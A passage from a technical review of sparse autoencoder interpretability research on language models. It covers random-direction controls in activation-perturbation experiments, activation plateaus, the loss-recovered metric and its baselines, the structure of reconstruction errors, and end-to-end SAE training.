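A commenter objected that the results would follow even without superposition if the model works properly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim replied that the results still required some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that computation in superposition needs. The post also acknowledged that the plateau result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

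### Why the control decides the answer

The simplest control is an *isotropic* direction, drawn so that every direction is equally likely. Its average G-value is the unweighted average over all dimensions, including those where activations hardly vary. A covariance-matched direction is weighted towards the dimensions where activations vary most, as SAE directions probably are.

Either the isotropic or the covariance-matched control can be harder to beat. In the earlier worked example, $u$ has variance 9 and G-value 0.002, and $v$ has variance 0.04 and G-value 2. An isotropic direction in that plane has an average G-value of 1.0. A covariance-matched direction mostly points along $u$, so its average is only 0.13. If the G-values were swapped, the isotropic average would still be 1.0, but the covariance-matched average would be 1.9. An isotropic control therefore makes SAEs look better than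 a covariance-matched control does if the model is more sensitive to high-variance directions, and worse if it is more sensitive to low-variance ones.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tests whether SAE latents can suppress personal information in a model's output, raises the possibility that isotropic directions do more damage than latent directions because they push activations away from the region where they normally lie. To address this, it keeps the size and position of each change but replaces the latent's direction with that of another latent from the same SAE, sampled 20 times. This is a good test of whether the chosen latent is special, but it can't show whether the dictionary as a whole is.

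A less obvious problem affected Heimersheim's comparison of real and artificial activations. Moving from an original activation $x$ towards a target $y$ produces

$$x + t\,(y - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,y$$

so the move adds the target and also subtracts the original. Halfway there, every feature of the original activation is down to half its strength. Adding a latent's direction leaves the original features in place. Since Lindsey had found that weakening a feature does much more damage than strengthening it, a control that subtracts the original activation is partly an ablation.

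Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, separated these effects by comparing five kinds of control direction:

| Control | How they made the direction | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any direction, with equal probability | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | From the original activation to an artificial one | Yes |
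| Covariance-matched mixture | Between two artificial activations | No |
| Real difference | From the original activation to another real one | Yes |
| Real mixture | Between two other real activations | No |

If activations are sums of features, a real mixture is a combination of true features, and any constant offset cancels out. However, some of those features have negative strengths, which may not be very meaningful in the model's computation.

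### What the better controls changed

Lee and Heimersheim shifted activations at the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small and averaged the resulting KL divergence over about 2 million tokens of web text. They varied the length of the shift from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations at that point are about 82 apart on average.

Both kinds of difference direction changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures did, confirming that subtracting the original activation inflates the effect. Without the subtraction, real mixtures and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect. The apparent advantage of real activations in Heimersheim's earlier experiment therefore probably came from the subtraction, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying so.

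The theory predicts only a modest advantage for real mixtures. A push spread evenly over 200 nearly perpendicular features changes each feature's reading by 0.07 of the push's length, while random noise typically changes a reading by 0.04. The result therefore removes one piece of evidence for feature-specific thresholds but is only weak evidence against them.

Covariance-matched mixtures changed the output more than isotropic directions did, so in this layer the model tends to be more sensitive to directions along which activations vary more. This gives some support to the hopeful view's assumption that squared error is a fair proxy for importance. It also means that comparisons with isotropic controls made SAE directions look better than they should.

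The same correction explained most of Gurnee's anomaly. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE reconstructions do far more damage than isotropic noise at the same distance. Replacing the isotropic noise with either kind of mixture generally brought the damage much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs of every sparsity they tried. However, the match varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why.

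On this evidence, SAE errors are neither pathological nor especially harmless. If SAEs kept the directions that matter most to the output and dropped the rest, their errors should do less damage than ordinary variation of the same size. For standard SAEs, Lee and Heimersheim found that the KL divergence curves stayed close to that of the covariance-matched control. Errors from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's output, did show something like the expected effect. When Lee and Heimersheim extended these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply.

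### Some latents do no better than the control

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the directions of individual latents that were not active anywhere in the text. In every SAE they tested, these directions affected the output more than isotropic random directions did. The latent directions had more effect than covariance-matched mixtures in some SAEs and less in others.

Sparser SAEs had more influential directions, whether they were standard or end-to-end. This may be because an SAE with few active latents per token has to explain more of the variance with each one, so its directions may lie closer to the high-variance directions, to which the model is more sensitive in this layer. Alternatively, each latent in a sparse dictionary may combine several things the model uses. A large effect would then indicate that the dictionary is coarse, not necessarily that it is more accurate.

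At roughly equal sparsity, with about 30 latents active per token, plain end-to-end SAE latents had the weakest effects. This surprised Lee and Heimersheim, who expected them to have the strongest because end-to-end training selects for effects on the output. A variant that also reconstructs later layers came closer to standard SAEs, and the gap narrowed for longer pushes. They suggest that end-to-end directions are more isotropic, which would make them less sensitive on average. They also warn that equal sparsity may be an unfair basis for comparison, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same sparsity.

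These results look less favourable to SAEs than Lindsey's, but the two experiments measured different things. Lindsey changed latents that were already active, and the largest effects came from removing them. Lee and Heimersheim added latents that were absent, and thresholds could hide the effect of a small push along an inactive feature. They acknowledge that the average KL divergence may also hide differences in the shape of individual curves, and the individual curves they examined were less clear-cut.

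### Activations assembled from latents

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether an artificial activation made from a combination of SAE latents behaves like a real one, as it should if the latents are the model's real building blocks. They took a real activation from after the first layer of GPT-2 small, encoded it, replaced its active latents with others, and decoded the result.

They chose the replacements in three ways. The simplest was to pick latents at random. A more careful method was to pick latents that were active about as often as the originals. The most careful method also kept the original angles between the strongest latent and the others, because latents that are active together in real text don't point in unrelated directions.

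The researchers then pushed real activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the late-layer activations changed most sharply. They measured this point both as a distance and as a share of the way to the target:

| Target of the push | Distance at the sharpest change | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Latents matched for frequency and angles | 21.7 | 56% |
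| Latents matched for frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| Latents chosen at random | 25.7 | 55% |
| Covariance-matched artificial activation | 26.2 | 65% |

When measured by distance, only the most careful construction came close to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relationships between latents matter, and that a real activation is more than a "bag" of latents. When measured as a share of the way to the target, the three constructions were almost equal, and even randomly chosen latents were much closer to real activations than the covariance-matched target was. Much of the apparent benefit of copying the angles therefore came from choosing targets closer to the starting point.

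Pushing an activation toward any of the five targets also subtracts some of the original activation, which is the problem Lee and Heimersheim identified. Comparing the targets is still informative because every push shares this component, but the amount subtracted varies with the target's distance and angle.

The artificial activations did worse than real ones as starting points. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed activations towards random targets and measured how soon the last layer's output changed by a fixed amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The most carefully constructed artificial activations had plateaus similar to those of covariance-matched noise, and the ones matched only for frequency had the least pronounced plateaus. The SAE's reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference. Although the artificial activations were built from dictionary latents,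 they lacked something about how latents combine in real activations, which the researchers suggest may include which latents occur together.

They also found a problem with using KL divergence to detect plateaus. When they moved the final activation in a straight line just before the model computes its logits, KL divergence still produced a step-shaped curve, although no later layer remained to correct errors. Some of the flatness in earlier KL plots could therefore come from the softmax or from KL divergence itself, so they mainly measured distances between late-layer activations.

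### Where plateaus come from

Plateaus also appear in models other than GPT-2 small. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from one real activation to another in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The output changed little at first, then jumped, then changed little again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In models with random weights, the output changed at an almost constant rate. The rate was also nearly constant in a trained model when the two texts were very similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that similar texts share a stable region. They saw such regions in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

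In 2025, Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the effect to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. They moved between two activations while holding the outputs of either the attention layers or the MLP layers fixed. Fixing the attention outputs changed the curves only slightly, while fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. A version of the model without layer normalisation behaved almost identically.

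This finding fits the idea that neurons use thresholds to suppress interference. But MLP layers would also produce plateaus if they simply sorted activations into categories, so the finding does not show that the model computes in superposition or that any particular dictionary is correct.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) later showed that matching the covariance does not make an artificial activation realistic in larger models, namely Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Real activations usually grew longer as they passed through the layers, while covariance-matched ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer of each model, ranking activations by this growth alone placed a real one above an artificial one at least 96% of the time. The artificial activations' growth became more normal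 as they passed through more layers, which suggests that the model was moving them towards more natural regions.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that moving an activation into another region can change what the model does. Llama activations from English and Chinese text lay in separate regions. Adjusting each shift so that the activation landed in the Chinese region made the model produce Chinese more reliably than a fixed shift did. They built their directions from known differences between texts, not from SAE latents. Their result is a problem for experiments that start from an artificial activation, but less of a problem for those that add a covariance-matched direction to a real one.

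### Single latents against mixtures of latents

A stronger test of a dictionary is whether the model responds differently to its directions than to mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated an activation towards a direction until a late layer's activation changed by a set amount, and recorded the angle. The sine of this angle measures how far the activation has moved along the direction, relative to its own length. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the distances needed for two perpendicular directions separately. If a mixture of the two has to move the activation by $m_1$ along the first and $m_2$ along the second, the researchers' formula is

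$$(m_1/s_1)^p + (m_2/s_2)^p = 1$$

They estimated the exponent $p$ by fitting this formula to many mixtures.

When $p = 2$, the model responds to the two directions no differently than to their mixtures. When $p$ is above 2, a mixture needs a longer push than the formula for $p = 2$ predicts. If features have thresholds, $p$ should exceed 2, because a mixture splits the push between two features and so needs a longer push to reach either threshold.

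The output Fisher metric cannot detect this, because it is quadratic and so always gives $p = 2$.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate feature with three controls in Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are average differences between texts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for pushes that strongly affect later layers. The hardest control was the average difference between randomly paired real activations, which has the same form as a contrastive direction but no shared concept.

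| Directions | Average $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences of real activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

This is the best evidence so far that a language model responds specially to some SAE directions, but the effect is small. If two latents are equally sensitive and $p = 2.28$, the formula implies that an equal mixture needs a push only about 4% longer than either latent alone, compared with 41% if their thresholds were completely independent. The SAE result covers only one model, one layer and the 33 most active latents in a dictionary of about 16,000. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the contrastive test in five other models and found $p$ above 2 in all of them, but they did not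 repeat the SAE test.

A low value could mean that SAE directions are imperfect versions of the true ones. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave values of 3 to 3.4, and tilting them to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals reduced the values to between 2.3 and 2.6. The toy network was very different from a language model, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim place little weight on its exact values.

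These findings are compatible with a preliminary report on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, in which the models responded to much shorter pushes along contrastive directions than along SAE latents. In most cases SAE latents behaved much like random differences of real activations, even when they were active in the text. The exponent $p$ compares each pair of directions with its own mixtures, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, so the model can be no more sensitive to a latent than to a control direction and the latent can still have $p$ above 2.

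The exponent also can't distinguish true features from the composite latents in Apollo Research's example of red squares and blue circles. Suppose the model has separate features for red, square, blue and circle, and the SAE has one latent for "red square" and another for "blue circle". A push along either latent is split equally between its two features, and the latents have no features in common. In the response model behind the formula, this split makes both latents less sensitive by the same factor, which cancels when the formula divides by $s_1$ and $s_2$, so the two latents give the same $p$ as two true features would. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tentatively report a related problem from unpublished experiments. When they searched for directions with the highest $p$, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

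### Random directions in recent applied work

Random controls also help test whether a particular latent causes a particular behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, pushed the model's activations along 50 random isotropic directions in each of three layers, at strengths taken from real latents. Between 40% and 72% of these directions visibly changed the text, including its tone, which became "melancholic" or "soft" in some cases. None produced the assistant-like behaviour that some SAE latents did. A visible change alone is therefore weak evidence that a latent is special, but a specific effect that random directions never produce is stronger evidence.

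The result can depend on the model. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares changes of equal size in two models that control robots. In π0.5, suppressing a selected latent cut the success rate to 77%, while a random direction cut it to 89%. In OpenVLA, the rates were 72.5% for the latent and 70.5% for the random direction, a difference well within the margin of error. Each comparison used one selected latent, so neither provides much evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

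### Sensitivity, and a little about the other senses

Most of these experiments measure sensitivity, meaning how much the model responds when its activations are pushed a given distance along a direction. GPT-2 small is more sensitive to SAE directions than to isotropic random ones, but not reliably more sensitive to them than to random directions with the covariance of real activations. This result is weak evidence of how much the model uses SAE directions on real text, because Lee and Heimersheim pushed along inactive latents by up to 101 units, and a latent may rarely or never reach such strengths on real text.

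Lindsey's ablations come closest to measuring the model's use of dictionary latents, because they remove latents from activations that contain them and record the loss. But Lindsey tested each latent only on tokens where it was active, so the results do not show how much it contributes to the average loss over all tokens.

Gurnee's comparison is related to coverage, but it controls for the size of the error. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length. If an SAE's errors increase KL divergence four times as much as noise of the same length, halving their length would reduce the increase to that of the original noise. An SAE could therefore make errors that are unusually harmful for their length and still preserve the model's predictions well, if the errors were short enough.

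Only the mixture experiment bears directly on whether latents are units of the model's computation. It gives a reason to prefer some latents to mixtures of them, which sensitivity alone can't do. It does not show that those latents aren't mixtures themselves, and it has not yet included the thousands of less active latents that make up most of a dictionary.

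## How much of the model's loss does a dictionary leave unexplained?

Pushing activations along dictionary directions tests one or a few directions at a time. A more common test measures the whole dictionary's coverage: researchers replace one layer's whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction on every token of ordinary text and record how much the cross-entropy loss rises.

### The loss-recovered score

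Many papers convert this rise into a score between 0 and 1. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's original loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than deleting the activation scores 0.

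Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with the layer destroyed is 13. The score is $(3-13)/(2-13)$, or 91%. Despite the high score, the SAE raises the loss by a full nat, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the true token from 13.5% to 5.0%.

The score is high because the baseline is so bad. Setting the residual stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text. A model that ignored the text and gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of only 10.8 nats and score 20% on this scale. One that predicted tokens only from how common each is would have a loss of perhaps 7.5 nats and score 50%.

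The baseline also varies with the part of the model under study. Deleting one MLP layer's output leaves the rest of the residual stream in place and might raise the loss by only 0.5 nats. A score of 90% would then mean an increase of 0.05 nats. If deleting the residual stream raises the loss by 11 nats, the same score would mean an increase of 1.1 nats. Replacing the activation with its mean usually raises the loss less than replacing it with zero, so the mean is a stricter baseline.

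Anthropic's April 2024 updates give typical figures from when this score was the usual summary. All the dictionaries had 131,072 latents, and the models were very small.

| Site | Active latents | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer, one-layer model | 100 | 0.03 | 98.3% |
| MLP layer, one-layer model | 20 | 0.13 | 91.4% |
| MLP layer, four-layer model | 264 | 0.07 | 96.8% |
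| MLP layer, four-layer model | 26 | 0.18 | 88.4% |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 82 | 0.10 | 95.7% |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 9 | 0.25 | 83.9% |

Loss recovered falls steadily as squared error rises, which gives some support for using squared error as a proxy in models of this size. But the table leaves out the losses behind the percentages, so a reader can't tell how many nats any of these dictionaries adds to the loss.

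### Nats, KL divergence and training compute

Reporting the rise in loss directly, in nats, avoids the baseline problem. KL divergence does too, and it also counts changes that improve predictions. For example, *DLM-Scope* reports that inserting SAEs usually raises the loss of ordinary language models but can lower it in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right.

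Neither measure shows how serious a given number of nats is. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a more natural scale, the amount of training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream and inserted its reconstructions into the model. The loss-recovered score was 98.2%, but the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

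A rough calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose loss falls by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. A model with a loss of 2 nats would then have reached about 2.25 nats with a tenth of the compute. If destroying the layer raises the loss to 13 nats, an SAE that raises it by 0.25 nats has a loss-recovered score of about 98%. In the earlier example, where the SAE raised the loss from 2 to 3, the equivalent model would have needed about 1/3,000 of the original's compute.

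The compute scale also reflects the model's original loss. Under the same assumption, a rise of 0.25 nats reduces effective compute by about 90% for a model with a loss of 2, but by only about 70% for a model with a loss of 4. Comparing models by their rise in nats therefore understates the damage to stronger models.

The conversion is difficult mainly because it requires a scaling law for the model's own family, and few people outside the company that trained the model can fit one. The comparison also doesn't show which abilities the damaged model has lost, since a large model with an SAE inserted may fail on different tokens from a small model with the same average loss.

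Gao and colleagues also tested how well squared error predicts KL divergence and the rise in loss. Both closely followed a power law in squared error when they held sparsity fixed and varied only the number of latents, but this relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. Squared error is therefore a good guide to coverage among similar SAEs, but less reliable for comparing different kinds.

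### Figures from recent dictionary suites

Several groups have released suites of SAEs covering many layers of an open model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It reports the rise in loss and the share of variance left unexplained, but not the loss-recovered score. Residual stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more than MLP and attention SAEs, although the share of unexplained variance was roughly the same for all three. An error in the residual stream affects the sum that all later layers read, while an error in an MLP output affects only one contribution to that sum.

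McDougall and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Their open problems include how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a different ordering for Qwen3 models, in which attention SAEs preserved the loss worst. The Gemma suite records attention activations before the attention layer's final linear map and the Qwen suite records them after it, which may explain part of the difference. In Qwen3-1.7B, residual stream and MLP SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and then gradually improved in later layers. Raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the loss.

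The older score remains in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for Pythia-70M, with zero ablation as the baseline.

### When explained variance rises and the loss gets worse

Explained variance can be even more misleading than loss recovered. In the earlier example with directions $u$ and $v$, a dictionary that keeps only $u$ explains 99.6% of the variance and raises the loss by 0.04 nats, while one that keeps only $v$ explains 0.4% and raises the loss by 0.009 nats.

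*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, looked for this kind of mismatch in real models. Its main sweep covered 36 SAEs on two Pythia models, at three depths and six levels of sparsity. In the middle layers, the larger model had higher explained variance at every level of sparsity, but inserting the SAE also caused a larger proportional rise in its loss. The gap was widest with eight active latents:

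| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations, per token | 227 | 4,131 |
| Squared error, per token | 44 | 161 |
| Explained variance | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Rise in loss with the SAE inserted | 66% | 76.5% |

Squared error was almost four times as large in the bigger model, but the variance was 18 times as large (first two rows), so the error was a smaller share of the variance (third row). Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. An SAE can score well by reconstructing such a direction while doing poorly on everything else. The larger model's reconstructions were worse by the loss and by two measures that do not divide by the variance, cosine similarity and the error's length relative to the activation's.

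The evidence that the loss gets worse with scale is much weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. With eight latents, the confidence intervals for the two models overlap, and each setting had only one training run. Each SAE was trained on just 10 million tokens, which probably left the larger ones undertrained. A follow-up with 100 million tokens and 32 active latents reversed the order, with the loss rising 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one. The log contains no comparison between the models at eight latents with more training, although extra training on the smaller model alone cut its rise in loss from 66% to 33%.

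Large released suites face a similar measurement problem. Language models often produce *massive activations*, in which a few coordinates take enormous values, and these can dominate the total variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports unexplained variance in 44 released SAEs for both the whole activation and its "content". *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, filters out activations with very large norms but does not specify the exact threshold, so its reconstruction figures are hard to compare with those of other suites.

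### What is in the reconstruction error

If an SAE's errors came only from missing some rare features, a larger dictionary should eventually find them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this by studying the errors of 329 released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others.

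They found that the errors were surprisingly predictable. A linear function of the original activation typically explained over 90% of the variation in the error's squared length, with a range of 70% to 95% across most SAEs. Predicting the whole error vector was harder. A linear map explained about half of it, with a range of 15% to 72%. This splits the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r(x)$$

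Here $B$ is the best linear map, $Bx$ is the *linear error*, and $r(x)$ is the remaining *nonlinear error*. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error arises because SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. SAEs also shrink activations, and the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but shrinkage alone would make $Bx$ parallel to $x$, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

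Larger SAEs had less linear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, however, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. If that trend continues, widening the dictionary will never remove this error. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' scaling laws had fitted much better when they included a term for error that does not shrink as the SAE grows. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, so the pattern may not be universal.

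Larger SAEs had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant closely predicted a larger SAE's squared error on that token. The extra latents therefore seem to have reduced error by roughly the same proportion across tokens, rather than mainly on those where the smaller SAE did poorly.

Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear error does. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length should be easy to predict linearly from the activation. This prediction was almost perfect for the original activations, worse for the linear error, and worst for the nonlinear error. They also trained a new SAE on each type of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its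 latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences fit their argument but are small, and they come from the errors of one SAE.

In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, adding either part of the SAE error, linear or nonlinear, back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more than expected. The nonlinear error therefore contains information the model uses. The experiment did not find that either part was unusually important for its size, which agrees with the corrected version of Gurnee's comparison, in which SAE errors did about as much damage as realistic variation of the same size.

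Adding back the linear part of the error, $Bx$, restores the model's performance without explaining it, because the map $B$ uses the full activation and $Bx$ is a dense vector with no list of active features. Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs might need a small dense channel alongside their sparse latents.

Replacing the encoder with a search for a better combination of latents for each activation, while keeping the dictionary fixed, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. This is evidence against the idea that the dictionary has the right directions and the encoder merely gets their strengths wrong. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10% of the total error, which could help researchers who trace circuits and have to include the error as a separate term.

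### Changing the model to suit its dictionary

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the loss added by inserting an SAE by adjusting the language model while keeping the SAE fixed. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ in place and adds a correction $AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. They trained these corrections to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

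On the Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30% to 55% of the gap between the loss with the SAE and the original loss. The improvement was largest for sparse and narrow SAEs and for larger models, where the gap was already wider. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 2B, whose original loss was 2.476 nats, inserting an ordinary SAE's reconstructions gave a loss of 2.60 after 59 hours of training. An SAE with an adapted model reached 2.57 within 12 hours.

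The effect was much larger when researchers inserted several SAEs at once, which they must do to follow a computation through sparse latents alone. Errors then build up from layer to layer. With SAEs at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. With SAEs at a different set of seven layers, the loss was 7.83 nats, and adaptation reduced it to 2.78.

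Whether adaptation recovers the original model's features or creates a different model depends partly on which weights change. In the Gemma Scope experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, so the activations, latents and reconstructions stayed the same while the later layers learned to make better use of the reconstructions. Those layers received only the reconstruction, not the original activation, so the information they used to close part of the gap must have survived in the reconstruction, perhaps indirectly through correlated latents. The original layers could not use that information properly.

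The improvement from adaptation suggests that at least a third or so of the damage comes from a mismatch between the reconstructions and the layers that take them as input. But adaptation doesn't make the dictionary a better account of the original model, because that model's later layers haven't changed. Researchers who want to explain the original model should therefore use the loss gap measured before adaptation.

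When Chen and colleagues adapted all layers, including those before the SAE, the activations changed too. SAEBench scores show this indirectly. After adaptation, ablating a few latents removed an unwanted correlation from a classifier more effectively, with the best score rising from 0.448 to 0.526. This test uses only the SAE and the model's activations, and the SAE did not change, so the improvement must have come from changes in the activations. Automated interpretability scores barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.830.

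An adapted model that matches the original's predictions may still compute them differently. One could test this by ablating each latent in both models and checking whether the same predictions change. If they do, explanations of the adapted model might also apply to the original. Whether they apply matters less to someone who plans to deploy the adapted model with its SAE in place, because that model uses the latents to compute its output.

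### Why good coverage does not identify the units

An SAE could leave the loss unchanged and still have the wrong directions. The later layers receive only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, not the individual terms the SAE added to make it. A dictionary with "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" can give the same $\hat{x}$ as one with "cat" and "car", in which case the loss, the KL divergence and the equivalent compute are identical. Only the sparsity requirement favours one set of directions over another, and Apollo Research's example of red squares and blue circles shows that it can favour the wrong set.

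Results from trained SAEs also suggest that coverage alone is not enough to judge a dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, were slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction but substantially better at separating independent concepts. They regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. Choosing between two such dictionaries by coverage alone would have favoured the one that mixed more concepts together.

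## Does training a dictionary on the model's output find different directions?

Researchers can also train SAEs for coverage instead of only testing for it. In May 2024, Braun and colleagues did this by including the model's output in the SAE's training objective. Their experiment also tests ordinary SAEs, which are trained on squared error. If that training already finds the directions that the model's loss depends on, training on the output should produce a similar dictionary and a similar loss. A large change would suggest that ordinary SAEs use part of their capacity for something else.

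### Three objectives

Braun and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The ordinary kind, which they call *local*, uses the standard objective of squared error plus a sparsity penalty. The *end-to-end* SAE has no squared error term. During training, the researchers insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the new next-token distribution $\hat{y}$ with the original $y$:

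$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i$$

The constant $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The model's own weights stay fixed, so only the SAE learns. A third objective adds a penalty for disturbing the activations in later layers:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{N-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N-1} \|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2$$

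Here $\ell$ is the SAE's layer, $N$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation at that layer with the SAE in place. The constant $\beta$ weights this *downstream* term. Neither of the two new objectives directly rewards accurate reconstruction at the SAE's own layer, so an SAE can leave out anything that later layers don't use.

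### Half the latents for the same loss

The change made a large difference. Between 50 and 300 active latents per token, both new kinds of SAE raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as local SAEs with the same L0. Braun and colleagues then picked three SAEs from layer 6 that did similar damage:

| Objective | Active latents per token | Latents active at least once | Rise in loss (nats) |
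|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Layers 2 and 10 gave similar ratios. The setup, if anything, favored local SAEs, because Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and training settings that worked best for local SAEs. Giving local SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much training text did not noticeably narrow the gap.

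Some improvement was almost certain, because the researchers trained the end-to-end SAEs on nearly the same quantity they then measured. Bricken and colleagues had kept the model's output out of training so that they could use it as an independent check. Braun and colleagues respond that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. Even if they are right, a low loss is no longer independent evidence that the dictionary is good.

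The gap also doesn't show that the directions differ. An SAE can lower the loss by assigning better strengths to the same directions, or by activating a better selection of them. Braun and colleagues compared the dictionaries directly to find out whether the directions changed.

### Fewer near-duplicates and some new directions

The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the SAE with the downstream term. Directions in local dictionaries are therefore more tightly clustered, as one would expect if these dictionaries split features more finely.

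A two-dimensional map of the layer 6 dictionaries showed some of the differences. In one region, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "directed by", while the downstream SAE's latents responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Another region, for words that open a new sentence or paragraph, had 67 local latents and 3 downstream ones. But the downstream SAE had more latents in a third region, 48 to the local SAE's 2, and these mostly responded to the marker between documents. Braun and colleagues picked out these regions by eye, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

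For each direction in the downstream SAE, the researchers found the closest direction in the local SAE. The similarities had two peaks, one for directions with close counterparts in the local dictionary and one for directions very different from anything in it. If squared error were a fully adequate proxy, there should be very few directions in the second group.

The new directions were no harder to interpret. When one language model wrote explanations of about 200 latents per dictionary and another used those explanations to predict activations, downstream and local SAEs with similar L0 scored about the same. Lee and Heimersheim also found that pushing activations along an end-to-end direction did not change the output more than pushing them along a local one.

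### A direction that only the local SAE keeps

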